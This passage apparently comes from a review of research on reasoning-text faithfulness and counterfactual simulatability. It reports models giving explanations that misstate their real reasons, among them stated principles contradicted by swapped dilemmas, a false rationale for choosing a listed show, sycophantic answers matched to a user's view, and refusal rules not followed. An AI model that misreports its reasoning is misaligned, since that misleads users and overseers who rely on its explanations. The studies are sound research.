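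Participants got 37.8 percent right on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 percent on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that people were choosing sentences that looked important but were not, rather than merely guessing. The difference between the two models was statistically significant, but there were only about 25 questions per model, so part of it may come from the particular questions.

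Pooling people's answers helped a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These majority choices were correct 40 percent of the time according to the results section, but 42 percent according to the abstract. The 42 percent can't be right for 25 questions, since 10 correct choices make 40 percent and 11 make 44, but it may come from a slightly different set. Getting 10 out of 25 right is weak evidence that the majority did better than guessing, since random choices would do at least that well about 7 percent of the time.

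### What a deletion measures

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg conclude that when people read a model's reasoning text, they build a story that differs from the model's actual process. This conclusion depends on whether deleting a sentence from the text reveals that process, and several questions printed in their appendix give reason to doubt that it does.

| Problem | Deleted sentence | Original target | How the new sentence began | Most common choice |
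|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in three cities | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | Works out Charleston's sheep as 4 times 20 | "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has" | Wrong |
| Interrupted download | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | Asks whether the restart loses all progress | "Let me break it down step by step." | Wrong |
| Discounted glasses | "Okay, let's see." | "Wait, is that right?" | "Therefore, the total cost should be" | Wrong |
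| Vacuum cleaner sales | A summary of the sales at each house | Proposes a variable for the starting number | Summarizes the sales at each house | Right |
| Dance class | "That leaves 20 - 4 = 16 students remaining." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | "Wait, remaining after contemporary?" | Right |

In the sheep problem, most people chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The calculation does need that fact, but the model had repeated it just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. This is a general weakness of deleting one sentence at a time. If sentences *a* and *b* give the same fact, the model may write the same target after losing either one and a different target after losing both. With *q* for the question and ≈ for sameness of meaning,

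*M*(*q*, *a*, *b*) ≈ *M*(*q*, *a*) ≈ *M*(*q*, *b*), but *M*(*q*, *a*, *b*) ≉ *M*(*q*)

The target then depends on neither *a* nor *b* under the definition. A reader who picks one of them has understood what information the model needs but missed that it appears twice.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures a step's effect on the answer twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in them. A step that looks unnecessary in the first measurement may matter in the second, where the earlier steps can no longer substitute for it.

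The download and vacuum cleaner questions have a different problem, which is that the model more or less wrote the deleted sentence again, a little later than before. The target changed because the model filled a gap, which is poor evidence that the original target had followed from the missing sentence. Excluding the sentence directly before the target was supposed to prevent this, but here other sentences came between the deleted one and the target. The exclusion also removes what is often the most obvious dependence. In another question about the dance class, where the target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", participants could not choose the statement that 25 percent is the same as a quarter, because it came directly before the target.

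Nobody could reasonably have guessed that "Okay, let's see" would determine whether the model stopped to check its total for the glasses. The model had already calculated the correct price, $64, and was about to state a total in a new sentence. Deleting the phrase changed whether the model expressed doubt at that point, but the test did not measure whether it changed the answer.

Temperature 0 makes such changes more likely to show up. Suppose a model gives "Wait" a 51 percent chance of coming next and "Therefore" 49 percent. At temperature 0, it will always write "Wait". If a deletion swaps the two probabilities, it will always write "Therefore", and the whole sentence will differ even though the probabilities barely changed. Comparing many continuations at a higher temperature, as Bogdan and colleagues do when they resample sentences, would show how small the change was.

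The deletion can also change the process it is meant to reveal. In the dance class problem, when the subtraction was missing, the model generated a question about what "remaining" referred to, which the complete text gave no reason to raise. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied this problem with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They changed a digit in one written step, for example from 511 to 611, and checked whether the next number changed to match. On average, it matched in 39.3 percent of cases. Even when the model only had to copy its total, it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the original otherwise.

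The model may often not have needed its written steps, or it may have noticed the altered digit and stopped relying on that step. Kang and colleagues suspected the second explanation after they let the model continue freely and examined 60 of the results. It had openly corrected the error in 73 percent of them. To test their suspicion, they made the same change inside the model at different layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation. For one of the steps, a change in the middle layers usually carried through to the next number, while a change in earlier or later layers usually did not. They conclude that a model can use a step in an undisturbed calculation but stop using it once a researcher interferes. Deleting a stock phrase is a milder disturbance than inserting a wrong number, but the model may still not carry on as before.

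None of this fully excuses the participants' low scores, because they knew that the question was about deletions and they had a hint. In the download question, the hint nearly repeated the deleted sentence, and most people still chose another one. They were evidently looking for sentences that mattered to the solution, as ordinary readers do, rather than ones whose deletion would change the next line. So the low scores show that people can't predict the effects of deletions, but are weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model solved the problem.

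### Problems that hardly need their steps

The choice of problems may also have lowered the scores. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg used easy arithmetic so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences. But a capable model can do much of this arithmetic without writing it down, and when it does, few of the written sentences have any effect. The targets also came early in the text, so many of them restate the problem or announce a plan rather than calculate anything.

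Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how the importance of steps varies with difficulty. They had small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from before and after each step. The difference in how often the continuations reach the original answer is the step's advantage:

*A* = (share reaching the answer after the step) − (share reaching it before the step)

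They call a step consequential if they are confident that it moves this share by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. With the smallest model, only about 2 percent of steps qualified. Almost every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one such step, while responses to GSM8K problems did so less often.

But a low advantage doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary. The continuations include fresh reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer will reach it from almost any starting point. Du and colleagues give the example of a long logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Each part of the working is necessary, but none has any advantage, because the model was going to get it right anyway. This also weakens their claim that larger models have effectively solved more problems before they begin to write, since those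 models may simply be more reliable at working through them.

A more direct test measures how strongly a model favors its final answer after each step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps don't change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. A reader who assumes the later steps helped the model reach its answer will therefore often be wrong, even if those steps are all correct.

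In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) avoided easy problems by keeping only those that a model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning text. They cut off each reasoning text once it was sufficient for the correct answer, which removed later checking and repetition. From what was left, they removed as many sentences as they could without losing the answer or making the text too unnatural for the model. Between 18 and 31 percent of the sentences remained, depending on the model and the problems.

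So most sentences were removable even when the model needed to reason. But removing sentences in random order left only slightly more of them, between 22 and 33 percent. Apparently, several different selections of sentences are enough to reach the answer, so there may be no single set of important steps for a reader to identify.

### Finding important steps in other texts

Human readers did much better in a small study in *GPO*, a paper on training models to reason (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Fifty students read five problems with a model's solution to each, and picked which of four steps was most critical. One step had been marked as critical using repeated continuations, and the other three were random. On average, 66 percent of students chose the marked step, with a range of 44 to 88 percent across the problems.

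But all five solutions were wrong, and the students, who could see the correct answer, were asked which step had contributed most to the failure. In one problem, the model had to count a microwave, a lamp, four cars, a stove, a toaster and a bed. It counted the stove as the fifth object, although the microwave, lamp and cars already made six, and 88 percent of students chose that step. They could find the error by counting, without knowing anything about how the model worked.

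Du and colleagues found a similar difference when they used models as readers. They trained models to predict the advantage of each step from the text, then looked at the 0.5 percent of steps that each model rated most important. In responses with a wrong answer, 55 to 60 percent of these steps were consequential, about the most that measurement noise allowed. In responses with a correct answer, only 8 to 16 percent were, although about 72 percent was achievable. Part of the difference may be an artifact, because models often commit to a wrong answer only in the sentence that announces it, and those sentences are easy to recognize.

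It is harder to tell which steps mattered in a correct solution, because important and unimportant steps can look alike. In one geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent. The text alone doesn't show that the first remark had no effect, though a reader might guess that the more specific one mattered more.

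This suggests why the students did well and the participants in the study by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg did badly. Readers can find a mistake by checking the logic, but a correct solution to an easy problem gives them few clues. The studies also differ in their questions and in how they measure importance, so a direct comparison would need the same people to judge correct and incorrect solutions by the same measure.

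Stronger models still have trouble reading correct solutions. Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify steps as removable or not, and it was right at most 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Small classifiers that used a reasoning model's internal activity reached at least 80 percent. This comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, since the correct labels also came from a method that used the models' internals, though the researchers repeated the test with other labels. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that earlier work, including the study by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, may have missed information by treating steps in isolation. That criticism doesn't apply to the human test, because participants could read everything before the target.

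Models also overlook missing steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from the middle of reasoning texts and asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini to judge how complete the texts were. All three rated the shortened texts as more complete than they were.

Some evidence suggests that the links between steps can make sense to a reader. Bogdan and colleagues blocked a model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. In the problem about binary digits, the measured effects linked the decision to recheck the first answer with the discovery of a discrepancy, and that discovery with an explanation of the error. A reader would probably have drawn the same links. This is only one worked example, but it shows that the poor match between readers and measurements depends partly on how researchers measure.

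### From dependence to explanation

In their later work on reasoning tokens as stored state, Levy and colleagues cite the human experiment as evidence that the text means something different to readers than to the model. The experiment supports this only weakly. A private code could produce low scores, but so could repetition, gaps that the model fills, and near-ties between possible next words. In the sheep problem, the ordinary meaning of the sentences explains the result once the reader notices the repetition.

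Their other argument doesn't need a private code. They describe a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, by writing down each number and using all the earlier ones to find the next. After 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, it calculates

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

and writes only "42". Every earlier number was necessary, and a reader could know this without having any idea how the program combined them. So even someone who scored 100 percent on the human test would know only which sentences mattered, and not what the model did with them.

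Knowing which sentences influenced the model's answer is important for steering, because someone who edits a sentence that has no influence wastes their effort. It is less important for judging an answer. Levy and colleagues accept that a valid sequence of steps can support trust in the answer if the reader checks each step and bases their confidence on that check, not on a belief that the text shows how the model works.

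Readers don't always need to know the dependencies to make a prediction either. The dance class has 20 students, of whom 4 take contemporary dance and 4 take jazz, and the problem asks what percentage take hip-hop. Someone who has followed the arithmetic that far can predict that the model will answer 60 percent, even if they don't know which earlier sentence made it write "Let me calculate 25% of 16."

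## Predicting the model's answer to a changed question

Readers who can't tell which written steps influenced an answer may still learn enough from an explanation to predict how the model will answer a changed question. Experiments on counterfactual simulatability measure how much explanations improve these predictions.

### How the test works

Hase and Bansal tested in 2020 whether explanations helped people predict how a model would behave on new inputs, and Chen and colleagues adapted the idea in 2023 for language models that explain their own answers. The test now usually has five steps:

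1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Change the question.
3. Show a predictor the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and have them guess the new answer.
4. Show the predictor the explanation as well, and have them guess again.
5. Ask the model the changed question and compare its answer with both guesses.

The gain from the explanation is the predictor's accuracy in step 4 minus their accuracy in step 3. Chen and colleagues scored only the guesses made with an explanation, so their results don't show how many of those answers a predictor could have guessed without one, for instance by assuming the model would repeat its earlier answer.

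In an item from the study by Hong and Roth, the original question was whether someone could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and the model answered no. In the changed question, the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The model had explained its first answer partly by the different shapes and weights, which suggests that it would now answer yes. But it had also written that Oscars exist to honor acting and that using them as pins would damage them, which suggests another no. The predictor has to decide which reason counted for more with the model, regardless of how they would answer the question themselves.

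If the changed question is too far from the original, the test measures something else. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To guess whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a predictor needs to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't cover.

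### Twenty-eight people predicting GPT-4

Hong and Roth gave the test to 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level, most of whom used language models often. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that take some general knowledge and a little reasoning. GPT-4's explanations included both reasoning text and justifications. Hong and Roth changed each of 50 questions in seven ways.

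| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" became stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a synonym or a broader term | 76% | 80% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
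| An "if" clause changed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| All questions, as reported | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, explanations raised accuracy by two percentage points. There were about 700 predictions in each condition. If they were all independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.614 × 0.386/700 + 0.634 × 0.366/700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, which is more than the gain itself. The result fits anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

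The predictions were not independent, because each person made many of them and the second phase repeated the questions from the first. Comparing each guess with its repeat could give a smaller standard error if the explanations changed few guesses. The two-point gain is a net increase of 14 correct predictions out of 700. It would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 predictions had changed between right and wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

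Participants' confidence rose much more clearly, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately confident", 4 "confident" and 5 "very confident". The ratings aren't probabilities, so they don't measure calibration exactly. But participants should have been right noticeably more often to justify such a large rise in confidence, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The explanations came in the second phase, so seeing the questions again may have contributed to the rise in confidence.

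Participants also wrote down how they reached each guess. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied to the changed question. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned a program that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant inferred that it would not describe many American students as guaranteed lunch at school. In another, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the second case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one. The two participants reasoned in much the same way, so it would have been hard for either to tell in advance whether the detail they picked out would affect the model's answer.

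Many explanations didn't address what had changed. For example, GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and the changed question then altered the conditions. The participant wrote that they weren't sure whether the model would still give the same answer. This may be why accuracy on "if" clauses was well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The type of change affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36 to 82 percent across types of change, so a study could report good or bad human predictions just by choosing different questions. Having models write the questions doesn't easily solve this problem. Hong and Roth told the models to write questions whose answers they could confidently guess from GPT-4's first answer, and people still did little better than chance on them.

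### Eighteen models and five model predictors

The same two-point gain means more when a predictor is already nearly perfect than when they are guessing. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30 percent of the errors. For the people predicting GPT-4, the gain is 0.020/0.386, or about 0.05. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanation, and a negative score means that explanations made predictions worse.

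Mayne and colleagues calculated this score for 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictor models. Most questions described a real record, such as a patient, an employee or a bank customer, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the patient had heart disease. The changed question described another real record that differed in at most two features. One of the seven datasets instead contained dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

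The scores ranged from 0.11 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a normalized gain of 0.35. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend among commercial models.

None of these models could have scored 1, because they sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers ran two of them repeatedly to estimate the score of a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. It would have scored 0.78 for Qwen3-32B, which actually scored 0.36, and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 0.35. So random variation in the answers accounts for only a minority of the remaining errors.

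The gain varied widely by subject. It was 0.43 on diabetes records but 0.06 on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions considerably worse (−0.30). In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle had led all five predictors to expect it to continue straight again. One pair of answers can't establish the real reason, but a preference for sparing women would fit both choices, while the stated principle fits only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

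Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it left every predictor with the wrong answer. Such explanations made up about 15 percent of those from the smallest models and 6 to 9 percent of those from the leading ones. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation. In the income records, these failures were no more common when a person's race or sex had changed, but were more common when education or occupation had. The researchers therefore suspect that the cause is models' trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than a habit of hiding prejudice.

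Better predictors gained less from explanations. Accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five, and from 79.4 to 84.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. The normalized gain, which accounts for room to improve, was 0.34 for Qwen and 0.23 for Gemini, so Gemini's higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemini predicted better without explanations than Qwen did with them, although the researchers tested Gemini on fewer pairs. The gain also shrank as the changed question differed more from the original, so an explanation is a better guide to close variations of a question than to a whole subject.

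### How much of the gain is specific to the model

Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer. In all five model families, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 0.359 with their own explanations and 0.317 with borrowed ones. Across the families, borrowed explanations retained between 88 and 95 percent of the gain. Models with similar training may weigh the facts in similar ways, in which case a borrowed explanation could be partly true of both. Even so, a gain of 0.3 is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears, because most of it remains when the explanation comes from a model that can't report on the other one's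 reasoning. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict the next answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, made a similar swap with reasoning text. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Giving GPT-5 mini Llama 3's reasoning text raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Much of the benefit therefore came from the text's information about the passage.

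In the same study, reasoning text raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while justifications raised it by only 3 to 4. But reasoning text is not always the better guide. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, the two kinds of explanation helped model predictors about equally. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3's final explanations helped more than its raw reasoning text, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long and the final explanation had to name the features that mattered.

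Reasoning text about a passage can also reveal the answer to a changed question. In one of the paper's examples, the changed question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the reasoning text, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Such text makes prediction much easier, but readers learn little from it about how the model makes decisions.

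### Unusual behavior in real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found no benefit from models' ordinary explanations. The study ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behavior and looked for its cause by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it gave the wrong range for the function's return values in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

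The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, then judged whether the edit would change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. They left out edits with effects in between.

The main experiment gave predictors tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of the tools helped. In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behavior, and showed the explanations to five predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

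The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict with Mayne and colleagues, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and it had a normalized gain of 0.29 in theirs. Karvonen and colleagues ran it without reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models in Mayne and colleagues' study didn't reason either, and their explanations helped. Stronger predictors can't fully explain the conflict, since the weak predictors didn't benefit either.

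Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks made the difference, which is plausible. A patient record lists a handful of features, and a model can help a predictor just by naming the ones it considered important. In an open-ended conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause of the model's response. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. The show was first on the list, and when the investigating model moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed Qwen3-8B's reasoning text would have predicted no change, because the explanation given there was that the show was a big hit.

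The researchers also made prediction harder by selecting cases of unexpected behavior, whereas the other study used ordinary records. Even the edits that had no effect were ones the investigating model had picked as promising. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models explain routine answers.

The predictors also differed in what they knew before they read the explanation. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had seen only the model's answer, such as "yes", so the explanation was their first look at its reasons. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors had already read a full response, which may have contained most of what the model later wrote in its explanation. There is some evidence that predictors do better when the conversation includes reasons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictors without any tools scored 0.87 in a separate set of cases where the conversation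 included reasoning text, compared with 0.81 in the main set.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Explanations seem to help when a model makes a routine judgment from a short list of known facts and the reader has seen only the answer. They seem to add little when a model does something strange in a long conversation that the reader has already seen, which is when users are most likely to ask for an explanation.

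### Training models to be easier to predict

Developers don't have to accept explanations as they are. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used the prediction test itself as a training signal. In their main setting, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. The training works as follows:

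1. The model answers both questions and writes reasoning text.
2. A predictor, which is another model, reads the original question with its reasoning text and answer, then guesses the answer without the cue.
3. If the guess is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning text to state the cue's influence correctly. It has ten attempts to produce a version that leads to a correct guess.
4. Training makes the helpful texts more likely and the misleading ones less likely.
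5. The cycle repeats, for up to six rounds.

The method doesn't try to stop the model from following cues. In one example, a woman has eaten her husband's last donut, and the user thinks this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed, reasoning that the act was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still gave the user's answer, but a reader could now tell that it would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

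Hase and Potts scored the results by taking the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers that a predictor caught and the share of other answers that it correctly didn't flag, so a model can't score well by blaming a cue for every answer. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the predictor caught 87 percent of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12 percent, while false alarms stayed below 3 percent. Telling models to write faithful reasoning was much less effective than training them to do it.

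The gain was only about 2 points when the changed questions were general ones, such as the same question about a different substance. On two of the four main question sets, the reasoning text became more useful to the predictor. On the other two, the predictor would have improved as much without the text, because the model's answers had become more consistent. There was no gain on general knowledge questions.

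With cues, a model mainly has to learn one kind of admission, and the predictor needs little else. The answer to a general question can depend on anything the model knows. Even among cues, the large improvement was limited to those that recommend an answer. When cues argued against an answer, the score rose only from 53 to 57 percent. Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and general questions, and training on one did not help with the other. Karvonen and colleagues cite the gap between 35 and 2 points as a sign that results with cues may overstate how well such training works in general.

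In one of their own training experiments, they trained the two Qwen models to explain unusual behavior, using the causes that the investigating model had found. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the stronger predictors were better able to act on the mistaken details.

In another experiment, they trained the models to answer directly whether an edit would change their behavior. Users can ask any chatbot this question, but untrained models answered it poorly. When asked whether removing a cue would change its answer, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. After training on roughly 40,000 examples, both did much better, and on new conversations they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the same material. But in tests with two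 small models, each could learn to predict the other as well as the other could learn to predict itself. The training therefore seems to teach a model facts about its behavior that another model could learn equally well. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found a small advantage for models' own explanations.

A developer can also change the behavior to fit the explanation. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model state rules for handling sensitive requests, then checked whether it followed them. In their main example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that it would refuse requests involving discrimination, but complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Their method rewards the model when its rules and behavior agree, and a developer can use this reward to train the rules, the behavior or both. Training the rules raised an outside model's score at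 predicting refusals from 36 to 92 percent. Stating such a rule is much easier than explaining an arbitrary answer, since the rule only has to predict whether the model will refuse a certain kind of request. But a rule may be more useful to a user, because it describes what the model will do before they ask.

### Whether models can stand in for people

Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors, and so did all of these training experiments. Models are cheaper than people and can make thousands of predictions, but an explanation that helps a model won't necessarily help a human reader.

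Hong and Roth found that people and a model predictor made the same guess on 60.1 percent of items without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. These figures match the paper's detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of its two predictors. For the stronger, GPT-4.1, agreement in the detailed results averages about 57 percent in both conditions.

Since there were only two possible answers, this is very low agreement. Suppose that a person is right 61 percent of the time, a model is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right or both be wrong on

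0.61 × 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.20 ≈ 0.57

or 57 percent of items. The observed agreement is about what one would expect from two predictors who have nothing in common except that each is sometimes right. A researcher could not use these models to tell which particular questions people would get wrong.

Researchers might still be able to use models to estimate how much explanations help people on average, but the evidence for this is also poor. On Hong and Roth's full set of questions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two for people. Part of the difference arose because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while people always had to choose.

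One condition gives an estimate of this rule's effect. In it, GPT-3.5 Turbo used GPT-4's reasoning text to predict GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. The predictor's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 80.7 percent, mainly because it guessed on 91.4 percent of questions instead of 56.6 percent. Its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 percent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its overall accuracy would have risen from 69.3 to 85.0 percent, so the rule accounts for about half of the 33-point gain. The remaining 16 points are far more than the one point that people gained on questions of this type, though people saw only a small sample of them.

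Model predictors may also gain more from explanations than people do because explanations reduce a bias that people don't share. Mayne and colleagues' predictors often expected a model's answer to change when it had stayed the same. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8 percent of such cases without an explanation and in 20.4 percent with one.

The human study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. With 700 independent predictions per condition, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 7 points. Detecting a two-point gain as reliably would require about 9,000 predictions per condition. Hong and Roth describe how closely models' predictions match people's as an open question. Answering it directly would require people and models to predict the same answers under the same rules. Mayne and colleagues' patient and employee records would be a good place to start, because explanations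 helped model predictors there and nobody has yet shown that they help people.

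## Presenting steps so that people find errors and do not trust too much

Explanations made Hong and Roth's participants much more confident but hardly improved their predictions. Interface designers decide how much of a model's work users see and how it looks, and they can test whether a display makes this problem better or worse. A good display helps people find wrong steps and trust wrong answers less than right ones. Users' own impressions, such as the transparency ratings in the *AI Chains* study, don't measure whether a display does either of these things.

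### Six formats for the same problem

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people in university classes to evaluate GPT-5's solutions in six formats. In one, the model simply thinks "step by step". Plan-and-Solve puts a plan before the working, and Least-to-Most breaks the problem into smaller questions. The other three formats were a direct answer, several attempts with a majority vote, and a solution based on a reusable template.

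The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents. The researchers started with 140 and kept the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, so that participants would not favor a format just because its answers were better. In nine of these problems, they planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, some faulty and some sound.

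| Format | False alarms on sound solutions | Found the error, of those who picked a step | Found the error, of all who were shown one | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 88% (21 of 24) | 11 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 50% (12 of 24) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 73% (19 of 26) | 11 |
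| Reusable template | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 44% (12 of 27) | 7 |
| Several attempts | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 65% (30 of 46) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 58% (15 of 26) | 3 |

People found the error more often in plain steps than in Plan-and-Solve, and this is the best-supported result. Counting everyone who was shown an error, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one of 90 such comparisons. The layout may not be the whole reason, because the errors planted in Plan-and-Solve may have been less clear. Among people who found the step with the error, none of the 12 shown Plan-and-Solve could say what kind of error it was, compared with 10 of the 21 shown plain steps.

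The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. If Plan-and-Solve and plain steps were equally good, a gap like the one between 2 and 5 out of 26 would appear about 40 percent of the time. The count also includes people who answered "I cannot determine", which is a milder mistake than pointing to a sound step. Plan-and-Solve was the favorite by only two votes, and five participants saw no difference between the formats.

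Participants also had to say which step mattered most, and they seldom agreed. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement. For the most important step, α ranged from 0.11 with the reusable template to 0.37 with several attempts. For the step that introduced an important supporting fact or rule, α was highest with the direct answer, at 0.48, and was 0.05 with Least-to-Most. Splitting a problem into labeled parts evidently did not make clear which part mattered. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since Nikankin and colleagues found that different selections of steps can be enough to reach the same answer.

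People rated their trust on a separate problem with no planted errors. They said they would rely most on plain steps (4.04 out of 5), followed by Plan-and-Solve (3.88). They were most inclined to check the direct answer, which averaged 1.84 on a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify). The other formats averaged between 2.30 and 2.64, so people felt less need to check when they saw more of the reasoning. That could be sensible when the reasoning is correct, but the ratings can't show whether people would have trusted incorrect reasoning less.

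The study has other limits. All the solutions came from one model, and participants could not ask it questions. Participants saw the same problem six times, so they could compare a faulty solution with sound ones, which ordinary users can't do. On the questions about documents, only Least-to-Most and the reusable template had planted errors, so the scores for these two formats cover a different mix of problems from the rest. Because each format used a different prompt, the solutions differed in wording and length as well as in structure.

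### The same steps in a different layout

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the steps the same and changed only how they looked. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four layouts. Each student checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, nine of which contained an error.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
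|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
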